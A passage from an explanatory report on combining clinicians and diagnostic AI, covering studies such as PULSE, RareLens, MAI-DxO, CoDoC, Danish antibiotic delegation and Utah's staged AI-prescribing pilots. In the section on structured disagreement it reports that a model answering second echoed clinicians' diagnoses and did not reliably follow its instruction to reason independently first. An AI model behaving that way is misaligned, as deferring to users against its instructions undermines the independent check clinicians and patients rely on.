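| PULSE's 35 errors: number corrected | 0–3 | 3–14 |
| PULSE's 47 right answers: number spoiled | 4–10 | 6–20 |
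| Right diagnoses out of 82 | 39–46 | 37–51 |

All five specialists who answered first did worse than PULSE alone. They improved greatly by adopting its diagnoses, but they corrected almost none of its errors. This probably also explains why their results on the rarest diseases were so similar.

Physicians who saw PULSE's output from the start disagreed with it more often, sometimes rightly and sometimes wrongly. One specialist got two more cases right than PULSE and one resident got four more, but chance could easily produce these differences. Different physicians used the two workflows, so some of the difference between workflows may come from the physicians rather than from when they saw the output.

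PULSE diagnosed Liddle syndrome and thyroid lymphoma, which residents left off their lists, but it also tended to choose rarer or more elaborate diagnoses than the evidence supported. For example, it diagnosed familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited cause of high cholesterol, as the much rarer form in which a patient inherits the faulty gene from both parents. A clinician who knows about this tendency could watch for it when deciding whether to overrule PULSE. The tendency might matter most in ordinary patients, but the study didn't include any.

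#### RareLens

*RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did include patients without rare diseases. Its system, also called RareLens, combines the reasoning of several language models to flag possible rare diseases at the first visit, diagnose patients, recommend treatment and predict outcomes. In the main comparison with doctors, 23 physicians from 10 hospitals assessed 371 rare-disease cases and 916 others. They answered first, then saw RareLens's output and could revise their answers.

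| Share of the 371 rare cases | Physicians alone | Physicians with RareLens | RareLens alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at the first visit | 36.9% | 56.9% | 78.4% |
| Still right after the first diagnosis | 7.0% | 32.4% | 52.3% |
| Right at every stage | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

After physicians saw RareLens's output, the number of rare cases they got right at every stage rose from about three to 37, but RareLens alone got 79 right. At the first visit, the physicians corrected 49.8% of their wrong decisions and abandoned 7.3% of their right ones. Chen, Zhou and colleagues suggest that physicians may have distrusted advice that contradicted them or held on to their first impressions, but the study did not measure either.

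The table covers only patients with rare diseases, so it leaves out false alarms. Overall accuracy at the first visit ranged from 76.4% to 82.9% across the three conditions. This range and the rates at which physicians changed their answers imply that assisted physicians were right on about 83% of all 1,287 patients, at least roughly matching RareLens alone. RareLens flagged about 80 more of the rare cases than assisted physicians did, but it must also have raised at least 70 more false alarms.

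False alarms would matter more in a general clinic, because rare diseases made up 29% of the cases in this test but affect an estimated 3.5% to 5.9% of the population. If 5% of patients had a rare disease and all the other rates stayed the same, assisted physicians would be at least six percentage points more accurate than RareLens alone at the first visit. RareLens would still find more of the patients with rare diseases than the physicians would. A hospital could change the balance between missed cases and false alarms by adjusting the risk score at which RareLens flags a patient.

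This is the reverse of the 2,000-case example, in which clinicians helped on edge cases and did harm on ordinary ones. Here the physicians missed many of the rare diseases that RareLens would have flagged, but they spared ordinary patients some unnecessary investigation. Both studies support giving an AI's suggestions to physicians who seldom see rare diseases, but neither gives much reason to expect those physicians to correct the AI when a patient has one.

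### Cases that are hard for doctors

Medical journals publish some cases because doctors found them difficult, and an AI may fail on different ones. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models in Dermatological Diagnosis* found that AI models and dermatologists tended to do well or badly on the same cases, but each also got some cases right that the other got wrong.

Microsoft's MAI-DxO shows a larger difference. It uses a language model to play a panel of five doctors, one of whom proposes diagnoses while another looks for evidence against the leading one. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The physician or AI starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a final diagnosis. A second language model has the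 full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If the file has no result for a test, this model makes up one that fits the case.

A later version of the study appeared in *Science* in October 2026. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the results were:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% |
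| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Physicians were 11 points more accurate on the typical cases than on the very hard ones, whereas MAI-DxO was three points less accurate on the typical cases. This suggests that doctors should not treat their own difficulty with a case as a sign that the AI is likely to be wrong. It doesn't prove that typical cases are harder for the AI, because the two sets differ in more than difficulty.

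The human baseline also varies more than the AI's score. In the 2025 version, physicians averaged 20% and MAI-DxO scored between 80% and 85.5%. The physicians in the *Science* study had reference materials, which may partly explain their better result.

The *Science* comparison tested physicians against MAI-DxO but did not test them together. If their errors were independent, physicians would be right on about 36% of the very hard cases that MAI-DxO got wrong, and always choosing the better answer would raise accuracy from 83% to about 89%. To improve accuracy by overruling MAI-DxO, physicians would have to correct its wrong answers at nearly five times the rate at which they changed its right answers to wrong ones.

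The simulation could not test the value of facts missing from the AI's input either, because physicians and MAI-DxO had access to the same case file. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that a hospital study is planned. Doctors there could learn things from patients that are not in any case file.

Lam and colleagues tested physicians and AI together in a 2025 *Lancet Digital Health* study of 35 consecutive case records from Massachusetts General Hospital. Resident physicians listed possible diagnoses, then revised their lists after seeing the one from OpenAI's o1, the best of five models. Their accuracy improved, which is evidence that AI assistance helps.

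The researchers also gave physicians' lists to the models. Lists pooled from several physicians made the models more accurate, while a single physician's list sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Pooling may help because it gives less weight to a mistake that only one doctor makes. The physicians evidently contributed useful information on these difficult cases, but the model gave the final answer, so the result is not evidence that a single physician should be able to overrule it.

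Some of the apparent benefit of collaboration can also come from fuller information. Contemporary Pediatrics' *AI tools enhance pediatric diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a study from Hospital Sant Joan de Déu in which language models outperformed clinicians on real children's cases, particularly rare diseases. The best result, 94.3%, came from combining AI with both human expertise and extended clinical information, so that figure alone does not show how much the clinicians contributed.

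### Atypical presentations, unfamiliar data and missing facts

The studies of PULSE, RareLens and MAI-DxO sort cases by rarity or difficulty, not by how closely a patient matches the textbook description of a disease, so they provide little evidence on atypical presentations. Emanuel and colleagues concede that doctors have sometimes matched or beaten AI on cases with atypical features, which makes it plausible that clinicians can contribute there. To show that overriding helps, a study would also have to let clinicians see the AI's answers and check whether the answers they overruled were incorrect.

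A study of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, shows how an AI can perform worse on unfamiliar data even when its main reported result stays the same. Kernbach, Schroeder and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing decision-making in glioblastoma surgery through an explainable human-AI collaboration*, built a model that predicts whether surgeons will remove all of the visible tumour, leave less than 10% of it, or leave more than that. They developed it on 601 patients from five hospitals and tested it on 174 from a sixth.

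Across all three categories, the model's AUROC was 0.76 on held-out patients from the original hospitals and 0.78 at the new one. But for operations that left more than 10% of the tumour, it fell from 0.84 to 0.69. Only 13 patients at the new hospital were in that category, so the size of the fall is very uncertain. The model was also overconfident at the new hospital when it predicted complete removal. A surgeon who knew only the overall result would not have known which predictions to doubt.

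The cases where an AI has low confidence aren't necessarily the ones where a clinician can help. Kernbach and colleagues examined their model's five least confident wrong predictions and found that a human expert had also been wrong on four. Many of the difficult cases were near the boundary between removing all of the tumour and leaving a little, where both the expert and the model struggled.

#### A test with ten patients

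On ten new patients, they also found an average accuracy of 0.53 for an expert, 0.73 for the model and 0.94 for an expert using the model. These averages suggest strong complementarity, although the 95% intervals for the model (0.60 to 0.87) and the combination (0.80 to 1.00) overlap.

With ten patients, the gap between 0.73 and 0.94 is only two or three predictions. Someone whose true accuracy was 73% would get at least nine out of ten right about one time in five. Kernbach and colleagues call the test a pilot and want larger studies to confirm the result. The test mainly measured assistance, since they report the accuracy of the final predictions but not how often the expert overruled the model or was right to do so.

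The glioblastoma model's inputs also left out the preferences of individual surgeons, which could be decisive. A colleague may know that one surgeon stops early near the brain's language areas and another continues. That knowledge might have helped the expert improve on the model, but so might the explanations shown with each prediction, or luck.

Tests based on shared case files measure the value of such knowledge poorly. Clinicians also have to correctly combine what they know with the AI's evidence, which the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study often failed to do.

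A more direct test would give clinicians the same cases and AI answers with and without one relevant fact, and count how many more of the AI's errors they corrected when they had that fact. It would also need to include facts that seem important but are not, to measure how often clinicians mistake an ordinary detail for a broken leg.

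## Arrangements that do not leave every override to the clinician

Clinicians often overrule an AI in the wrong cases, so researchers have looked for ways to take some of that choice away. The table lists the main arrangements and how each affects the formula *t* = (1 − *r*)*a* + *rh* + *κ* or the quantities behind it.

| Arrangement | Who gives the final answer | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral | The AI or the clinician, whichever a rule assigns to the case | The rule, not the clinician, determines *r* and *κ* |
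| Pooling | A formula that combines their separate answers | Nobody overrides anybody, so *r* and *q* no longer apply |
| Structured disagreement | The clinician, or a second clinician | Error overlap, and the shares of wrong and right AI answers overruled (*s* and *f*) |
| Staged review | The clinician at first, later the AI | *r* falls towards zero and *t* towards *a* |

### Deferral based on the AI's confidence

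*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) presents CoDoC, a system that works alongside an existing diagnostic AI. The AI gives each image a confidence score. If the score falls within a certain range, clinicians read the image as they would without AI. Otherwise the AI's answer is final. Clinicians never see the AI's answer, so they cannot accept its errors or overrule it when it is right.

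CoDoC finds the range from past cases for which the hospital knows the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the true diagnosis. It estimates whether the clinicians or the AI did better at each score, and a setting controls how heavily missed disease counts relative to false alarms. Few past cases with disease share any one score, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores.

The best-known test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres between 2012 and 2015. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, and a third opinion can settle disagreements. Using CoDoC to choose between the AI and this double reading reduced false positives by 25% at the same false-negative rate, and cut readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The 25% may be slightly too high, because double reading correctly cleared 96.1% of women without cancer and CoDoC 96.9%, which implies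 a reduction of about a fifth.

These results are retrospective. The researchers used the readers' original decisions to calculate what would have happened if CoDoC had assigned the cases. In a real programme, readers would see only the scans that CoDoC sent them, and they might read this unusual mix differently.

CoDoC also worked with a single reader. The published figures imply that the first reader was 92.3% accurate alone and the AI 93.4%. Sending 15% of the scans to the reader and leaving the rest to the AI raised accuracy to 96.0%. With *r* as the share of cases sent to the reader, *κ* is about 2.7 percentage points, assuming CoDoC and the AI alone used the same cut-off for calling a scan suspicious. The whole gain came from fewer false alarms. But accuracy is a poor measure of screening. Only 1.6% of the women had cancer, so calling every woman healthy would have been 98.4% accurate.

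#### Where confidence scores fail

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial AI systems that use chest X-rays to decide who needs a tuberculosis test. All five outperformed the radiologists, but CoDoC still improved on three of them. Clinicians who are less accurate overall can therefore improve results if a rule picks the right cases for them.

The rule did not improve on the two best systems. To find out whether a better rule could have, the researchers trained the rule on the test cases, which gives it an unfair advantage. Even then it barely beat the AI alone. Radiologists may still have been right in some cases that these systems got wrong, but the scores did not separate those cases from the rest.

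The same weakness matters for edge cases. If the AI is as confident in a wrong answer as in its right ones, CoDoC will leave the case to the AI and no clinician will see it. A decisive fact that nobody gave the AI, a "broken leg", cannot change its score and so cannot trigger deferral. Deferral therefore protects patients only from errors the AI makes when its score is in the deferral range.

CoDoC can adapt to unfamiliar patients if a hospital has suitable records. The breast-screening AI became less accurate when applied to a new group of American women, but CoDoC outperformed both the AI and the readers after training on local cases. For British women over 70, whom the AI wrongly flagged more often than readers did, CoDoC sent more scans to readers but did no better than the readers alone.

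Dvijotham and colleagues call for prospective studies. The Swedish MASAI trial, which was prospective, tested a related arrangement in which an AI's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read a mammogram. Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues (2026), in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, report that among more than 105,000 women, AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' workload by 44% without more false positives. This supports using AI to direct radiologists' attention, but because a radiologist still read every scan, the trial did not test what happens when no radiologist looks.

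### Leaving doctors the cases where they know more

A rule can also send clinicians the cases where they probably have information the algorithm lacks. *Complementarities between algorithmic and human decision-making* (Ribers and Ullrich, 2024) studies this with Danish family doctors treating suspected urinary infections. The doctor can prescribe an antibiotic at the first visit or wait about three days for a laboratory result. Waiting leaves infected patients untreated, while unnecessary prescriptions promote antibiotic resistance.

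Ribers and Ullrich trained an algorithm to predict infection from records such as age, past prescriptions and earlier test results. They compared doctors' actual decisions in 48,406 consultations with two alternatives. Under full automation, the algorithm prescribes whenever the predicted risk is above 40.5%. Under delegation, it prescribes above 60.1%, waits below 32.0% and leaves the 52.8% of patients in between to the doctor. They chose these cut-offs to keep the number of infected patients treated at the first visit unchanged.

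The accuracy figures in the table follow from the published totals. A decision counts as right if an infected patient gets an antibiotic or an uninfected patient does not.

| | Doctors | Algorithm alone | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected patients treated | 11,402 | 11,402 | 11,402 |
| Uninfected patients treated | 7,470 | about 8,810 | about 5,950 |
| Decisions right | 69.3% | 66.5% | 72.4% |

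Full automation increased unnecessary prescriptions by 17.9%, but delegation cut them by 20.3%. Delegation was more accurate than either the doctors or the algorithm alone, with a *κ* of about 4.4 points.

Under both full automation and delegation, the algorithm overrules the doctors, and the one-half rule applies to its reversals too. Full automation would reverse 39.7% of the doctors' decisions, and about 47% of those reversals would be right. Delegation would reverse only 15.0%, and about 60% of those would be right.

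Doctors contributed most at medium predicted risk, where they also used urine dipsticks and microscopes most often. The algorithm's data did not include the results of these tests or the patients' symptoms. The algorithm did better at very low and very high predicted risk. Among the 100 patients with the lowest predicted risk who received an antibiotic, only 27 had an infection.

These are again calculations from past decisions, and they assume that doctors would obey the rule. Doctors might also test fewer patients if an algorithm made almost half of the decisions. Ribers and Ullrich chose the cut-offs using the outcomes of the same consultations, but they report that a clinic could get similar results by updating its cut-offs frequently.

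The rule would also replace a right decision with a wrong one in roughly 2,900 consultations, and about 3,300 infected patients would have to wait for treatment because their predicted risk was low. A doctor who knew something decisive about one of these patients could not act on it. Letting doctors override the rule in such cases would help only if they did so as rarely as Meehl advised.

### Showing advice only when clinicians are unsure

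Agarwal and colleagues also favoured dividing cases between radiologists and AI over having radiologists use AI on every case. Ramesh and colleagues describe a more detailed proposal from Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on that experiment. The AI would read the cases where its confidence is high, and clinicians would handle the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they were unsure.

This arrangement should prevent many wrong overrides, because clinicians could not overrule the AI's most confident answers. It would also spare confident clinicians unhelpful advice.

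But if the AI handles every case in which it is confident, clinicians receive only the cases in which it isn't, and that kind of advice did harm in the radiologist experiment. The scheme therefore needs two confidence thresholds. Above the higher one, which should be very high, the AI decides alone. Between the two, its advice is still good enough to show and could help an unsure clinician. Below the lower one, the clinician would work without it.

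The scheme also depends on clinicians knowing when they are likely to be wrong, and the clinicians in the antidepressant study did not know this. A clinician who is confidently mistaken would never see the advice that might have corrected her. Ramesh and colleagues describe the proposal and the experiment behind it, but they do not describe a trial of the complete scheme.

### Pooling independent answers

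A hospital could combine the clinician's and the AI's answers instead of choosing between them. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* summarises a 2025 *PNAS* study in which Zöller and colleagues combined 40,000 lists of possible diagnoses from physicians with the answers of five language models, using more than 2,000 written cases. The cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project, which *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) describes as an online platform where physicians and medical students solve teaching cases.

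Mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than individual physicians, single models, groups of only physicians or groups of only models. Even one physician combined with one model did better than either alone. Amoei and colleagues note that the physicians' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors differed from one another, which helps explain why mixed groups were more accurate.

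Suppose a pooling rule gives one point to each party's first diagnosis and half a point to its second. A physician lists a blood clot in the lung and then pneumonia, one model lists heart failure and then pneumonia, and another lists bronchitis and then pneumonia. Pneumonia wins with 1.5 points, although it is not first on any list. Unlike choosing among first choices, pooling can therefore find the right answer when every first choice is wrong.

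This is strong evidence that physicians and models have complementary knowledge, but it is not evidence about clinicians' overrides, because the physicians never saw a model's answer and researchers combined the answers afterwards. A physician who had seen the model's list might have dropped her own right answer or rejected a right answer from the model.

The difference can be large. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists gained nothing on average from seeing the AI's probabilities, but a statistical combination of the AI's and the radiologists' assessments would have outperformed most of the radiologists.

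A hospital that adopted pooling would need clinicians to answer every case without AI, so pooling would save them no time. The hospital would also have to decide what happens when a clinician disagrees with the pooled answer. If clinicians can reject it, the problem of overrides returns, and they have fewer errors to correct because the pooled answer is more accurate. The results come from teaching cases, not real patients.

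### Order and structured disagreement

Everett and colleagues left the final answer to the clinician but had the AI make a table comparing the clinician's diagnoses with its own and listing the evidence for and against each. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when it answered second. Both scores were close to the AI's score alone.

These percentages are scores on a 19-point scale, not shares of cases diagnosed correctly. Graders gave most of the points for plausible diagnoses and good reasoning, and only two for the final diagnosis. A clinician could score 89% with the wrong final diagnosis, so the results cannot be used as *h* and *t* in the formula.

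The clinicians who answered first provide more direct evidence on changed decisions. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores on the part of the test on final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Perfect scores on this part rose from 61 to 88 out of 146. The scores do not show how often the clinicians overruled the AI.

When the AI answered second, its analysis was less independent. It repeated the clinician's diagnoses more often, and it recommended all of the clinician's next steps in 52% of the sampled cases, compared with 24% when it went first. The model did not reliably follow its instruction to complete its own analysis before considering the clinician's answers. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the trial report, quotes that instruction.

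A hospital can send the AI the case without the clinician's answer and compare the two answers afterwards. The clinician should also commit to her answer before seeing the AI's, since otherwise she may copy it. These steps keep error overlap low and make disagreement a more useful warning.

When the clinician and the AI disagree, Amoei and colleagues would send the case to an independent second clinician. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with an 85% accurate AI, the first clinician and the AI disagree on 250, and the AI is right on 150 of those. The second clinician would have to be right on more than 60% of the disagreements to improve on the AI, and on more than 68% to do better than the first clinician did when she settled them herself. That may be hard, because the disagreements are likely to include many difficult cases and a second clinician may make the same mistakes as the first.

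### Staged review in Utah

Utah is testing an arrangement in which clinicians gradually stop checking the AI's decisions. As Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports, the state has allowed a company called Nolla Health to use AI to write first prescriptions for acne. Adult patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'*, describes the company's three stages:

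| Stage | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation |

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and is not a state endorsement of the product. To reach the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The company may not disclaim liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs.

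In the first stage, physicians can stop a wrong prescription before it reaches the patient, but in the second they can only correct it later. By the third, the patient usually receives whatever the AI prescribed, so combined accuracy is close to the AI's own. That could be an improvement if physicians were mostly overruling correct prescriptions, but one cannot tell from the agreement target whether they were.

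If an approved prescription counts as agreement, the 95% target means an override rate of 5% or less, which physicians could also reach by hardly checking the AI. The target is even less reliable in small samples. An AI that physicians would agree with 92% of the time in the long run has about an 18% chance of reaching 95% among 100 patients.

The third stage could also miss uncommon errors. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and five are wrong but lead to no reported side effects. A 10% random sample has about a 59% chance of containing none of the five. Accepting this risk is sensible for acne, since most mistakes will do little harm, but the same sampling rate would be harder to defend for more dangerous drugs.

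Utah set stricter targets in a similar pilot for renewing psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, with a target of more than 98% agreement with the AI. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go to the pharmacy, with a target above 99%, before monthly sampling begins. The AI must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects warning signs such as suicidal thoughts or mania, or if the patient asks for one.

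Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter raising concerns about an earlier renewal pilot, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replies to it. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns that under such designs human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That description fits the third stage, although continuous review protects patients only if physicians' overrides are mostly right.

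Utah could test whether physicians' overrides improve prescriptions. For each sampled case, a physician would write a prescription, then see the AI's, then make a final decision. Independent specialists would judge the physician's first prescription, the AI's prescription and the final decision. The state could then end routine review if overrides were not improving the prescriptions, rather than because physicians seldom overruled the AI.
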